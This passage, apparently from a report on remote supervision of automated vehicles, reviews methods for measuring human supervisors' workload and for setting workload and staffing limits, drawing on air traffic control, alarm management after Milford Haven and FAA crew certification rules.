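Air traffic control often uses an even shorter scale, Instantaneous Self-Assessment, in which a cue such as a flashing light prompts the controller to press one of five buttons. *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)* defines level 3 as a busy pace that the controller could keep up continuously. At level 4, less essential tasks are suffering and the controller could not go on for very long. At level 5, the controller is behind and losing track of the full picture. Level 1 means having nothing to do and feeling rather bored, so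 the scale also detects some underload. Repeated ratings give a profile of workload over the shift instead of a single number.

An early test of the method, *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (1996), found that the ratings correlated with ratings made afterwards, with heart-rate variability and with performance on a tracking task. The drawback is that answering interrupts the supervisor, which can add to the workload or make performance worse. The most overloaded supervisors are also the least likely to have time to answer.

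### When ratings miss a difference

Babaei and colleagues tested whether NASA-TLX could distinguish an easy task from a hard one. They had 98 people type sentences with a single key, pressing it when a moving highlight reached the right group of letters. The highlight moved once a second for some participants and twice a second for the rest. Participants needed 11.8 steps per character at the faster speed, compared with 5.6 at the slower one, so the faster version was clearly harder to get right. Yet its average unweighted NASA-TLX score was 48, against 52 for the slower version, and the difference was not statistically significant.

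They took this as evidence that the questionnaire was not sensitive enough. But each step in the faster version took half as long, so the average time per character was almost the same in both, at 5.9 and 5.6 seconds. People who let the highlight go round again may not have found the faster version much more demanding. Each participant also tried only one speed, with no other to compare it to. The experiment therefore gives more reason to doubt comparisons between different people's ratings than to doubt ratings in general.

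People can also misjudge their own effort. Matthews and colleagues describe a driving simulator study in which participants rated their effort lower on wider lanes, even though they drove considerably faster. Supervisors who are used to skipping checks could likewise report a comfortable workload. They might be right, but the rating only measures how loaded they feel, so it doesn't show whether they are doing the job properly.

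### How a second task reveals spare capacity

A second task can reveal differences in spare capacity that don't show up in how well people do their main job. The experimenter tells people to put the main job first and use whatever capacity remains for a simple task. If they do worse at the simple task, the main job is presumably using more of their capacity. In *Evaluating mental workload during multitasking in simulated flight*, for example, the screen always showed a number, and participants pressed the matching key whenever they could. Each correct answer brought up the next number, so the total number of correct answers gave a rough measure of their spare capacity.

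The detection-response task, which the international standard ISO 17488 sets out for research on driving, uses a simpler signal called a probe. Every three to five seconds, a small light comes on or a device vibrates against the skin, and the person presses a button attached to a finger. A press between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the signal counts as a hit. The task measures the average response time and the share of signals the person missed.

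Suppose a supervisor responds to a signal in 0.35 seconds when doing nothing else, 0.45 seconds during an easy request, and 0.80 seconds during a hard one. During the hard request, the supervisor also misses one signal in five. The supervisor may answer both requests correctly, so an error log would show no difference between them. The response times show that the hard request leaves much less capacity for anything else. They don't show that it imposes about twice the workload, because nobody knows how many milliseconds correspond to a given share of a person's capacity.

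The comparison has to use responses given during requests. A supervisor who gets ten one-minute requests an hour spends most of the hour waiting, so an average over the whole hour would mostly reflect the waiting.

The type of signal also matters. A light competes with a video feed for the supervisor's eyes, while a vibration leaves the eyes free but may miss an overload that is mainly visual. Multiple-resource theory predicts both effects, and Matthews and colleagues note that the method's validity depends on this match between the probe and the main task. Slow responses can also have a physical cause. In one of their examples, drivers respond more slowly on bends, which could be because following the curve takes thought or because their hands are busy turning the wheel. A supervisor drawing a path with a mouse could also respond slowly because their hand is busy.

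The most common criticism, which *Workload (OGHFA BN)* mentions, is that the second task may interfere with the first. A signal every four seconds requires 900 button presses an hour from someone who might otherwise answer ten or 20 requests. That is acceptable in short simulator sessions but not in live operation. It would also ruin a study of underload, because the signals would keep the supervisor busy. Some people also give the second task priority despite the instructions, so their response times look good while they do the main job worse. Researchers can check for both interference and misplaced priorities by running the same sessions without the second task and comparing how well people do the main job.

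For longer studies, a real but unimportant part of the job can serve as the second task. A control room might record how quickly supervisors acknowledge routine messages from a depot, provided a late acknowledgement does no harm. This disturbs the work less but produces fewer responses to analyse.

### Signals from the body

Sensors can record continuously without asking the supervisor to do anything. Researchers use four signals in particular:

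| Signal | Usual change as mental workload rises | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Pupils widen | Brightness of the room and screen |
| Heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats | Variation falls | Movement, breathing, emotion |
| EEG, the brain's electrical activity, recorded at the scalp | Slow theta waves increase at the front of the head and alpha waves weaken | Eye and muscle movements |
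| Blood-oxygen imaging, using near-infrared light shone through the forehead | Oxygen levels rise at the front of the brain | Movement, blood flow in the scalp |

Changes in blood oxygen lag several seconds behind the brain activity that causes them. In a control room, a supervisor's pupils will widen when they look from a bright map to a dark street scene, whatever their workload. An alarming event can change a supervisor's heartbeat before they have done any work on it.

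Physiological signals also vary greatly between people. Resting heart rate depends on health and fitness, so the change from a person's own resting level is more informative than the raw figure. The signal that responds most to mental work also differs from person to person. Roscoe recorded pilots' heart rates alongside their workload ratings and found that the two agreed poorly for about one pilot in five. He did not know why, but suspected that heart rate in those pilots did not reflect how aroused the brain was.

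Body signals also respond differently to different jobs. Matthews and colleagues summarise four simulation studies, in settings including nuclear plant control and unmanned vehicle operation. Making the work harder raised people's own workload ratings every time and changed at least one body signal, but which signals changed depended on the setting. In some cases heart-rate variability went up with task demand, the opposite of the usual pattern. A company could not assume that a formula from a flight simulator works for robotaxi supervisors.

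Developers usually train a program to classify workload, for example as low or high, from several features of a signal. The accuracy they report depends heavily on how they test the program. The easiest test uses data from the same person and session for both training and testing. Testing on another day is harder, because electrodes sit differently and people's signals change. Roy and colleagues reported in 2022 on a competition in which 11 teams had to identify three levels of difficulty in the multitasking test from EEG. The recordings came from 15 people who each did three sessions a week apart. Although the teams could train their programs on earlier sessions from the same people, none reached 60% accuracy, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

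A program meant for new staff has to work for people whose signals were not in its training data. This is an even harder test because people differ so much, and it is the relevant one for a company that doesn't want to recalibrate the system for every supervisor.

Workload is harder to measure in field conditions. Dehais and colleagues recorded EEG from 22 pilots in real flights and reported in 2019 that a program could distinguish low from high workload about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The pilots watched an instructor fly in the low-workload condition and flew the aircraft themselves in the high-workload condition, so the program may have relied partly on the difference in movement. Outside such experiments, researchers usually have no known level of workload to check the program's output against, so they rely on ratings despite their faults.

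Even an accurate program for detecting overload can give mostly false alarms if overload is rare. Suppose a supervisor is overloaded in ten out of 200 five-minute periods, and a program correctly classifies 90% of the overloaded periods and 90% of the others. It finds nine of the ten overloaded periods but also raises an alarm in 19 of the other 190, so 19 of its 28 alarms are false. Such a program could still help researchers compare two designs over many hours, where individual errors matter less, but it would be a poor basis for taking vehicles away from a particular supervisor.

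### Behaviour, logs and task models

The easiest data to collect come from the software that supervisors already use. It can record when each request arrived, when the supervisor opened and answered it, which camera views they looked at and what they clicked. Recording this doesn't interrupt the supervisor, and the records cover every shift.

It helps to split response time into the wait before a supervisor opens a request and the time they then take to answer it. The wait depends mostly on the queue. The answering time depends on how difficult the request is and how carefully the supervisor examines it. Suppose the answering time falls from 90 seconds to 60 whenever more than five requests are waiting, and supervisors open one camera view instead of three. Either busy periods bring easier requests or supervisors are skipping checks. Comparing requests of the same type and planting test cases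 would both help to determine which.

Babaei and colleagues cite research in which people coped with overload by working harder, to their own detriment, or by changing their goals. The queue may look normal in both cases. Logs are nearly blank whether a supervisor is thinking, watching or asleep, so they are a weak measure of underload.

Some systems combine logs with a task model, a table of how much each task should demand of the eyes, ears, voice, hands and mind. *SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020) used one in a version of the multitasking test in which people walked between four screens. Every five seconds, a program estimated five components of workload (cognitive, physical, visual, auditory and speech) from the last 30 seconds of data on heartbeat, breathing, posture and speech. The program needed the task model to make accurate estimates, so it also needed information about what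 the person was doing.

The program inferred which tasks the person was doing from their last input, such as a joystick movement, and added the nearest other task. This is reasonable when every task needs frequent inputs. But a remote supervisor might study a video for a minute without touching anything, and the program would still count whatever they last clicked on as their current task. Heard and colleagues built the estimates to decide when the automation should take over tasks, so such an error could lead it to take over the wrong one.

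Task models can also estimate workload before anyone does the job. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) proposes using simulated agents to forecast NASA-TLX scores. Such forecasts could help a company reject a bad interface before building it. But they predict how a typical person would respond to the task's demands and can't show that the supervisor on shift slept badly, so they don't replace measurement.

### Why the measures disagree

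In *Assessment of the static upright balance index and brain blood oxygen levels*, 24 people did a demanding simulated flight task and 21 served as a control group. Scores on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire were clearly higher in the flight group. A reaction test given before and after the task also separated the groups, but a test that combined a memory task with tracking did not. Timing may explain some of the difference between these measures, because participants rated the flight itself on the questionnaire, while the tests could detect only effects that lasted beyond it.

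Other disagreements are harder to explain away. Researchers call it dissociation when two measures that should move together don't, or move in opposite directions. In Yeh and Wickens's classic 1988 account, as Matthews and colleagues summarise it, workload ratings respond more to the number of tasks people are doing than to how much the tasks compete for the same mental resources or how hard the responses are to carry out. A supervisor with two easy jobs that don't interfere might therefore report a higher workload than one with a single difficult job, but perform better.

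Later evidence also shows that higher workload ratings often don't correspond to worse performance. Matthews and colleagues list ten results from tasks that demand sustained attention, each with 101 to 342 participants. If workload were a single quantity that limited performance, people who reported more of it should have done worse, but they did in only four of the ten. In a simulated drive designed to be tiring, workload ratings had practically no relation to steering or to how quickly drivers responded to hazards.

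Faulty instruments are part of the explanation, but Matthews and colleagues doubt that perfect ones would agree. How loaded a person feels, how the body reacts and how the person divides attention between tasks are three different things, and they have no strong reason to move together. Averaging them into one index would be a mistake, because a rise in one could cancel a fall in another. The disagreements can be informative if the company looks at the measures side by side:

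| Pattern | A likely explanation to check |
|---|---|
| Ratings rise, performance stays the same | Supervisors are coping by working harder and have less in reserve |
| Ratings stay the same, checks become shorter | Supervisors are cutting steps to keep the workload comfortable |
| Ratings are low, responses to a rare request are slow | Supervisors have too little to do and their attention has drifted |
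| Heart signals change, ratings and performance don't | Movement or stress, not necessarily mental work |

Matthews and colleagues offer two ways to handle this. One is to identify the separate things being measured and build a better measure of each. The other is to judge a measure purely by what it predicts, without claiming that it captures workload itself. A company setting a limit can take the second approach, since it mainly needs early warning of missed cases. But it must then retest the measure whenever the job or the interface changes, because it doesn't know why the measure worked.

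### A combination for a control-room study

A defensible study tests the company's own supervisors in a realistic simulator. Each supervisor should work at several request rates, including a nearly empty period and a surge, and the order of the rates should vary between supervisors. Researchers can then compare each person's results across rates, which avoids the worst problem with ratings and body signals, that they differ from person to person. Researchers can also plant cases with known answers to check whether supervisors are still making correct decisions.

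The logs would run throughout every session. In half of the sessions, supervisors would also do a detection-response task that uses vibration and rate their workload from 1 to 5 every few minutes. The other half would repeat the same request rates without the task or the ratings, to show whether measuring changed the work. After every session, supervisors would fill in the six NASA-TLX scales without the pairwise comparisons. If a session included a surge, they would also rate it in stages while watching a replay. With four request rates and half-hour sessions, each supervisor would need four hours plus training and breaks, probably spread over two days. The near-empty sessions may need to be longer, since attention takes time to fade.

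An eye tracker is the most useful sensor to add. Its pupil readings are hard to interpret, but it records whether the supervisor looked at the rear camera before approving a manoeuvre. EEG and blood-oxygen imaging are difficult to justify unless the company has a specific question it can answer with them and the expertise to analyse the data.

The company should choose the measures it will rely on before the study begins, because if it has a dozen to choose from, one is likely to correlate with errors by chance. It should also analyse each supervisor's results separately before pooling them, because the average can look acceptable even when two of 12 supervisors are already missing cases.

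In live operation, the company has to drop the probe and rely mostly on the logs and planted cases, with occasional short ratings. Ratings also become less trustworthy once they have consequences for the supervisor. Supervisors have a reason to press 5 if they want a lighter shift, or 3 if they fear for their jobs. The company can reduce this distortion by keeping individual ratings away from managers who decide on pay and promotion, and by treating a run of high ratings as a reason to look at the logs, even when the queue is short.

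## Finding the level at which supervision fails

A workload rating or a response time shows roughly how loaded a supervisor is, but not whether they are missing hazards. To set a workload limit from such measurements, a company has to increase supervisors' workload until they start to fail at the tasks the safety case relies on, then set the limit some way below that point. Several well-known limits have quite different origins, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse one.

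### Raising the demand until people miss things

The company first chooses an outcome to measure, such as the share of hazards that supervisors miss or answer too late. The deadline depends on the hazard, since a supervisor must respond sooner to a vehicle stopped on a level crossing than to one stopped in a car park. Before the study starts, the company also uses the safety case to set the highest failure rate it can accept, so that the results can't influence this limit. If a fleet meets 20 situations a year in which only the supervisor can prevent a crash, and the safety case allows one crash a year, supervisors may fail in at most 5% of them.

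A simulator study with planted hazards can then measure the failure rates, provided its highest level of task demand is well above any the company plans to run. Some hazards should be requests in which the vehicle proposes a dangerous plan, and others should be failures that the vehicle doesn't report. The hazards have to be rare, because people who expect one every few minutes will look for it. A few should follow a long quiet period.

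In an invented example, 12 supervisors each face 25 planted hazards at each of five fleet sizes. They miss 2% of the hazards with two vehicles, 2% with four, 3% with six, 9% with eight and 21% with ten. If the miss rate rises in a straight line between six and eight vehicles, it reaches 5% at:

6 + 2 × (5 − 3) ÷ (9 − 3) ≈ 6.7 vehicles

The limit is therefore six vehicles, before any margin, but it depends on the criterion as much as on the supervisors. A fleet with 50 dangerous situations a year could accept missing only 2% of them, and its limit would be four vehicles. No fleet size in the study would meet a 1% criterion. The misses with two and four vehicles probably have little to do with workload, so to meet that criterion the company would need a better display or a safer vehicle rather than a smaller fleet.

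### How many hazards the study needs

The 3% miss rate at six vehicles comes from nine misses out of 300 planted hazards. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true miss rates reasonably compatible with a result. The table shows what these intervals would be if the researchers had planted 100, 300 or 1,000 hazards at each fleet size.

| Vehicles | Miss rate | 100 hazards | 300 hazards | 1,000 hazards |
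|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 4 | 2% | 0.6–7.0% | 0.9–4.3% | 1.3–3.1% |
| 6 | 3% | 1.0–8.5% | 1.6–5.6% | 2.1–4.3% |
| 8 | 9% | 4.8–16.2% | 6.3–12.8% | 7.4–10.9% |
| 10 | 21% | 14.2–30.0% | 16.8–26.0% | 18.6–23.6% |

A cautious company would want the whole interval below 5%. With 1,000 hazards at each fleet size, it could allow six vehicles. With 300 it could allow only four, and with 100 it couldn't justify even two, although the miss rates are the same in all three cases.

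Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat every hazard as independent. Researchers learn less from showing 25 hazards to one person than from showing them to 25 different people, since someone who misses one hazard is more likely to miss another. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.05, also an invented figure, testing each person on 25 hazards increases the variance of the estimate by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. The 300 hazards are then equivalent to about 136 independent ones. The upper end of the interval rises to 7.4% for six vehicles and 6.0% for four, and the study no longer supports either number of vehicles. Recruiting more supervisors would narrow the intervals more than showing additional hazards to the same 12 people.

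The study takes longer when hazards are rare. Planting 25 hazards at each of five fleet sizes takes about 21 hours per supervisor at one hazard every ten minutes, and 125 hours at a more realistic one per hour. Most companies will plant hazards more often than is realistic, and the measured miss rates will probably be too low. They can recover some precision by also recording response times, because every answered hazard then adds information, whether or not the answer was right.

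### Margins for weaker supervisors and bad days

The 12 supervisors in the invented study missed 27 hazards with eight vehicles. If two of them account for 15 of those misses, those two missed 30% of their hazards and the other ten missed 4.8%. The ten could then supervise eight vehicles under the 5% criterion, but that many would be dangerous for the other two. The company can set everyone's limit by the weakest supervisors or set individual limits. Individual limits need more data than this study provides, because each supervisor faced only 25 hazards and a single miss changes that person's miss rate by four percentage points.

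Volunteers in a simulator are also likely to be rested and careful. Hand's *The Keys to Operator Performance*, a trade magazine article about industrial plants, reports that operators' error rates doubled on the ninth day of work after eight days of consistent performance. One such finding is not enough to set a staffing rule, but doubling the miss rates is a reasonable way to test a limit. In the example, the doubled rates are 4% with four vehicles, exactly 5% with five and 6% with six. The company would have to choose four vehicles if it wanted any room for error on a bad day.

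Air traffic controllers make similar allowances. *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* gives an example in which controllers can safely handle 45 aircraft an hour when traffic is smooth and level. Planners might reduce that to 38 if traffic arrives in waves, or to 30 if a seasonal airport will add many departures and arrivals. A margin with a stated reason is easier to defend than a round percentage and harder for a manager to trim later.

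The limit also needs a time period. Senger, a controller at the Maastricht control centre, says the values that define a sector's capacity there include an hourly rate and the number of aircraft entering in any 20 minutes. An hourly rate alone would allow most of an hour's traffic to arrive at once.

### Where 70% utilisation comes from

The figure engineers quote most often is 70% utilisation. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*, trace it to a 1978 study by Schmidt, who combined air traffic control simulations with a queueing model. In that study, the average task delay rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65% to 75%.

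Queueing accounts for much of that rise. With one supervisor and requests arriving at random, the standard formula gives an average wait of 1.9 times the average time needed to answer a request at 65%, 3.0 times at 75% and 5.7 times at 85%. The wait grows increasingly steeply, with no abrupt change at 70%. Schmidt's result is a good reason to worry about delays, but a perfectly attentive supervisor who never tired would produce the same pattern.

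Later experiments did measure performance. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain found that people redirecting simulated cruise missiles did significantly worse above 70% utilisation, and Lee and colleagues mention a similar effect in a 2010 study of people who controlled several drones with the help of planning software. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2010), Donmez, Nehme and Cummings tested 74 people with a mixed team of unmanned vehicles and found that vehicles waited longer for attention when utilisation was high. Their simulation predicted the results more accurately once it included this effect. This suggests that busy people lose time switching attention, on top of the delay from the queue.

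Lee and colleagues also ran an experiment of their own, and it doesn't show a threshold. Twenty-eight people with no air traffic experience chose speeds for simulated aircraft so that they wouldn't collide. They worked in bursts of 75 to 240 seconds, separated by breaks of 7.5 to 30 seconds, so that they were busy about 90% of the time overall. Within each burst, utilisation since the start of the last break climbed from as little as 33% to 90%. The chance of an error rose along a straight line:

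chance of error = 0.235 + 0.136 × utilisation

The error rate is 28% at a utilisation of 33%, 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%. It does not rise sharply at 70%, and even the lowest of these rates would fail any reasonable safety criterion. Utilisation always rose with time since the last break in this experiment, so the two effects are hard to separate, and nobody worked at a steady 50%. Still, the result shows why a company should decide on an acceptable failure rate instead of looking for a utilisation at which errors rise sharply, since there may not be one.

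The length of the bursts did not significantly affect errors, and errors did not build up over trials of up to 20 minutes. This is mildly encouraging for jobs with frequent short breaks but has little bearing on a 12-hour shift.

### The same number in air traffic control

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, also uses 70%, but for a different quantity. Its planning method, CAPAN, simulates a day's traffic through a sector, the block of airspace that one small team controls. Each event, such as an aircraft entering or two aircraft coming into conflict, triggers tasks with preset durations. CAPAN adds up each controller's task time over an hour. Russo explains in *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology* that a sector reaches its theoretical capacity when these tasks take up 42 minutes of the hour, or 70%. CAPAN classes 32 to 41 minutes as a heavy load.

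The remaining 18 minutes cover recuperation and work that the simulation can't represent as events, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. A controller at CAPAN's 70% could therefore be busy for nearly the whole hour, whereas a drone operator at 70% utilisation may have 30% of the time free. EUROCONTROL calls the total "workload", but it is closer to task demand because the preset durations are the same for every controller.

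According to Russo, EUROCONTROL arrived at the threshold during the first CAPAN studies by adjusting the simulated tasks alongside real-time simulations. The threshold therefore depends on the task list, and anyone who adds a task or changes how long the tasks take has to check the threshold again.

Other countries use other percentages. In ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025), a record of questions and answers from an event organised by the UN's aviation agency, one participant asks how EUROCONTROL chose 70%, when Brazil and Saudi Arabia use 60% and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses 90%. Another asks why the FAA uses 90% when most other models use 60%. Vern Payne, answering for the FAA, says its automation takes over duties such as coordinating flight plans, which leaves controllers more time to keep aircraft apart. If each aircraft took 36 seconds of work, the three percentages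 would allow 60, 70 and 90 aircraft an hour. The FAA originally got the 36-second figure from observers who sat behind controllers with stopwatches. Payne's explanation is plausible, but automation also adds monitoring work that observers with stopwatches may miss.

Even with a fixed threshold, the limit depends on how the threshold is applied. *Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation* (Flynn, Benkouar and Christien, 2003) compared ways of applying CAPAN's 70% threshold to 14 sectors at Maastricht. One method adjusts the traffic until the busiest hour reaches the threshold. Another plots controllers' task time against the number of flights for every hour of the day, fits a curve, and reads off where it crosses 70%. The second method tends to give a higher capacity because it gives simple traffic the same weight as complex traffic. For one sector, the busiest-hour method gave 36 flights an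 hour and the curve gave 49.

Flynn and colleagues argued that planners, like controllers, should expect the worst. They discarded every point below the curve, leaving only the hours in which a given number of flights had caused more work than usual, and fitted a new curve. The sector's capacity fell from 49 to 42. In a second version, they kept only the three lowest flight counts that had produced each level of work, and got 39. A robotaxi company could similarly fit the relation between the number of vehicles and task time using only its logs from rainy evenings and roadworks, instead of the whole month. Maastricht's planners did not consistently follow either approach when they officially declared capacities. For one sector they declared 33 flights an hour where CAPAN's busiest-hour method gave 42, and for another they declared 50 where it gave 45.

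### Red lines on rating scales

The wording of some rating scales suggests where to set a limit. A pilot who gives a 7 on the ten-point Bedford scale reports that the workload was not tolerable, and a controller who presses 4 on the five-point scale used in air traffic control reports that less essential tasks are suffering. A company can reasonably treat either answer as a warning, although it reflects the person's own judgement of what is tolerable.

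Scales that run from 0 to 100 have no such wording. In 1988, Reid and Colle proposed a red line of about 40 for one such scale, the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique. Grier's *How High is High?* pooled published overall NASA-TLX scores in a meta-analysis so that researchers could see whether a new score was relatively high or low. Hertzum (2021) reviewed scores from clinicians, which provide a fairer comparison in hospitals.

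Norms like these show how common a score is, but not how safe it is. If a supervisor's score is higher than three quarters of published scores, the job feels more demanding than most tasks that researchers have studied. Many of those tasks were probably easy, and some may have been too hard to do well. A company that set its limit at the 75th percentile would be basing it on which tasks researchers chose to study.

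The company can use workload ratings to set a limit once it has matched them with failures. Suppose supervisors in the invented study gave average NASA-TLX scores of 50 with six vehicles and 58 with eight. The miss rate reaches 5% a third of the way between the two, at a score of about 53. The company could investigate when ratings approach 53, but only for that job, display and version of the questionnaire.

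### Alarm limits after Milford Haven

Process plants limit the number of alarms per operator, partly because of an accident at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm disturbed several units that morning, and operators spent about five hours trying to stabilise the plant while liquid built up where it shouldn't have. In the last 11 minutes before escaping hydrocarbons exploded, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The explosion left 26 people with minor injuries and caused about £48 million in damage.

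The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated and blamed other problems as well as the number of alarms. The plant's designers had prioritised the alarms badly, the displays gave operators no clear overview, and a valve that the control system showed as open was shut. With fewer alarms, the operators might have had time to work out what was wrong, but they would still have had misleading information.

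Five years later, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published a guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, with benchmarks for how many alarms one operator should get:

| Situation | Alarms per operator | EEMUA's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Steady operation | More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| Steady operation | One every two minutes | Likely over-demanding |
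| Steady operation | One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Steady operation | Fewer than one every ten minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| Ten minutes after a major upset | More than 100 | Definitely excessive |
| Ten minutes after a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| Ten minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |

Separate limits for steady operation and upsets are a strength, and robotaxi companies could set a separate limit for surges in the same way. But the existing limits are based on industry experience and judgement, not on measurements of how many alarms operators miss at different alarm rates. The 275 alarms in 11 minutes at Milford Haven were far above any plausible threshold, so they don't help determine whether 20 would be too many.

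An alarm count also ignores how much work each alarm causes. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says every alarm should have a defined response, and operators should have enough time to carry it out before conditions get worse. A better test based on those principles is how much of the operator's time the responses take up. If the average response takes four minutes, an alarm every five minutes keeps the operator busy 80% of the time, which is hardly manageable. If it takes 20 seconds, the same alarm rate takes up less than 7% of the operator's time.

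### The same people watching cars and drones

Whether one threshold can serve two jobs depends partly on how much the jobs differ for the same person. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University in England monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. After about ten seconds of uneventful travel, a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles closed in at 15 metres a second. Participants reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order, then rated their workload with NASA-TLX and their situation awareness with a second questionnaire.

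Each person did three trials in each of six conditions. They monitored the car and the drone with screens alone, with a vibrating vest alone, and with both. The vest buzzed at a spot matching the direction of each approaching vehicle.

| Average rating | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, screens only | 4.74 | 5.44 |
| Workload, vest only | 4.64 | 5.53 |
| Workload, both | 4.81 | 5.79 |
| Situation awareness, screens only | 21.28 | 15.98 |
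| Situation awareness, vest only | 23.69 | 21.52 |

People rated the drone as more work than the car and felt less aware of its surroundings. Threats to the car could come from eight positions at one height, and threats to the drone from 14 positions at three heights. Even with one vehicle per person, workload differed noticeably between the two types, so a limit on the number of vehicles would allow a different workload for each.

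In all six conditions, people who reported a higher workload also tended to rate the situation as more demanding, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.90. Wang and colleagues take this as support for the theory that workload and situation awareness draw on the same limited attention. A simpler explanation is that the two questionnaires overlap. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of control-room operators' ratings in which this demand scale and several NASA-TLX scales measured largely the same thing, while people's understanding of the situation was separate.

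The vest raised overall ratings of situation awareness without significantly changing workload ratings, so a workload limit would not have distinguished the better displays from the worse ones. But people also rated their awareness higher with the screens off than with them on, which is a reason to be cautious about the ratings. Self-ratings of awareness can reflect confidence, and the analysis does not cover how accurately people reported the hazards.

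The experiment can't locate a threshold because it had only one level of demand for each type of vehicle, no time limit for answering, and a tone that signalled each hazard seconds after the trial began. Adding several demand levels and scoring the reports for accuracy would turn much the same set-up into a threshold experiment.

### Borrowing a threshold from another job

Someone setting a workload limit for a new job usually has no data of their own, and a figure borrowed from another setting is better than none. Figures from queueing theory are the safest to borrow, because requests pile up in much the same way in any control room. The limit still depends on the number of supervisors, since a pool of ten can run at a higher utilisation than one person for the same wait. Miss rates are the least reliable to borrow because they depend on the display, how often the automation fails, and what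 a miss looks like.

The various 70% figures measure different things, so they don't independently confirm a natural limit. Schmidt measured delay, Cummings and Guerlain measured performance, and EUROCONTROL counts only some of a controller's work. People may well cope badly above about 70% in many jobs, but a company still can't infer from these figures how many hazards its own supervisors will miss at 69%.

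A company should use a borrowed threshold as a temporary limit, with a wide margin, until it has tested its own supervisors. In ICAO's record for new route systems, Payne similarly advises being conservative about capacity at first and adjusting it as experience grows. But a company may come to treat a few months without an accident as sufficient experience. Cook and Rasmussen described organisations moving their margins outwards on that evidence. The company should raise the limit only after measuring misses at the higher level, and should repeat the tests when the software, the display or the mix of requests changes.

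### Looking for a lower limit

The same method can show whether supervisors have too little to do, but the sessions have to be much longer. Supervisors watching two vehicles may miss 2% of hazards in half an hour, and far more after three uneventful hours. Researchers would lower the demand in steps, run each session for hours, and introduce a failure near the end.

The first failure in a session would make the supervisor more alert for a second, so each session gives roughly one useful observation. At three hours per session, 300 observations take 900 hours for a single level of demand. Companies will have to rely more on response times, and on eye tracking to see whether supervisors are still looking.

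It is also unclear how much performance falls. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) had people supervise a team of simulated unmanned vehicles for several hours with very little to do. They were distracted most of the time, and their attention declined as the hours passed, but their performance did not necessarily drop. They did better in some respects and worse in others than people in an earlier study with a moderate workload. Participants who kept more of their attention on the mission did better, and the top performers either concentrated intensely or switched their attention in ways that kept them engaged.

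Whatever workload the task required, Hart's participants found extra things to do and drifted towards a similar utilisation, well above what was needed. Busier participants were better at finding and destroying targets, but their activity also made the automation worse at tracking them. A minimum for logged utilisation would therefore be a poor safeguard, because bored supervisors can meet it by making unnecessary inputs.

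A limit on how long supervisors watch would be easier to enforce. If response times stay steady for 90 minutes of quiet watching and then lengthen, the company can rotate supervisors before the 90-minute mark, without inventing work for them. Rotation only helps if the next person arrives alert and has time to learn what the vehicles are doing.

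## Writing the limit into certification and staffing rules

A company that knows how much work its supervisors can handle may still give them more in a busy season, unless a regulator can stop it. Some regulators set the number of people on duty. Others make the company prove that its proposed crew can do the work, and a few require only that human oversight be effective.

### Airliners and the proven cockpit

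To certify an airliner in the United States, a manufacturer has to establish how many pilots the aircraft needs. *Minimum flight crew*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations that the FAA last amended in 1965, requires a crew "sufficient for safe operation", considering the workload on each member, how easily they can reach and use the controls, and the kind of flying involved. *Appendix D to Part 25* lists six workload functions: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the engines and systems, and making command decisions.

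Neither text sets a maximum workload. The FAA's *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993), guidance that is still active but not mandatory, describes how a manufacturer can show that its crew is large enough. The manufacturer usually chooses the crew size at the start of the design and predicts the workload, and later tests check the prediction.

One method calculates the share of available time that the pilots' tasks take up, much like utilisation. European airspace planners would compare such a figure with a fixed threshold, but the FAA says these percentages have no absolute meaning. They are useful for identifying busy moments for further testing and for comparing the new cockpit with one already in service.

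That comparison is the most common basis for accepting a design. It is less useful when the new cockpit significantly changes the pilots' duties or the level of automation, and the manufacturer may then need realistic simulation or flight tests. Either way, the FAA does not make a final decision until qualified pilots have flown the aircraft. It strongly recommends including airline pilots as well as test pilots. The flights should cover bad weather, busy airspace, long working days, equipment failures and the complete incapacitation of one pilot.

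Pilots and observers fill in questionnaires, which the FAA treats as coarse rankings rather than precise measurements. The aircraft passes only if the certification team agrees that properly trained pilots can do all the work in Appendix D. If the tests reveal a problem, the manufacturer would probably redesign a system or change procedures to spread the work more evenly.

Judging each cockpit against an earlier one avoids the need for a universal workload threshold. However, each new cockpit could pass while being slightly more demanding than the last, and the total increase could be large after several generations. The FAA offers some protection by asking in its guidance for a review of the older aircraft's service record, so that the new design doesn't repeat its problems.

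The guidance also explains why the FAA has been reluctant to approve airliners with one pilot, although the certification rule doesn't forbid them. Between January 1980 and July 1989, US airline flights had 51 cases of pilot incapacitation, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft each time. On flights under the general flying rules, 262 cases led to 180 deaths, all of which the FAA attributed to flying with a single pilot. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ in their aircraft and their pilots' health, but it does show that a second pilot can take over if the other is incapacitated, as well as share the workload.

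### One pilot awake in the cruise

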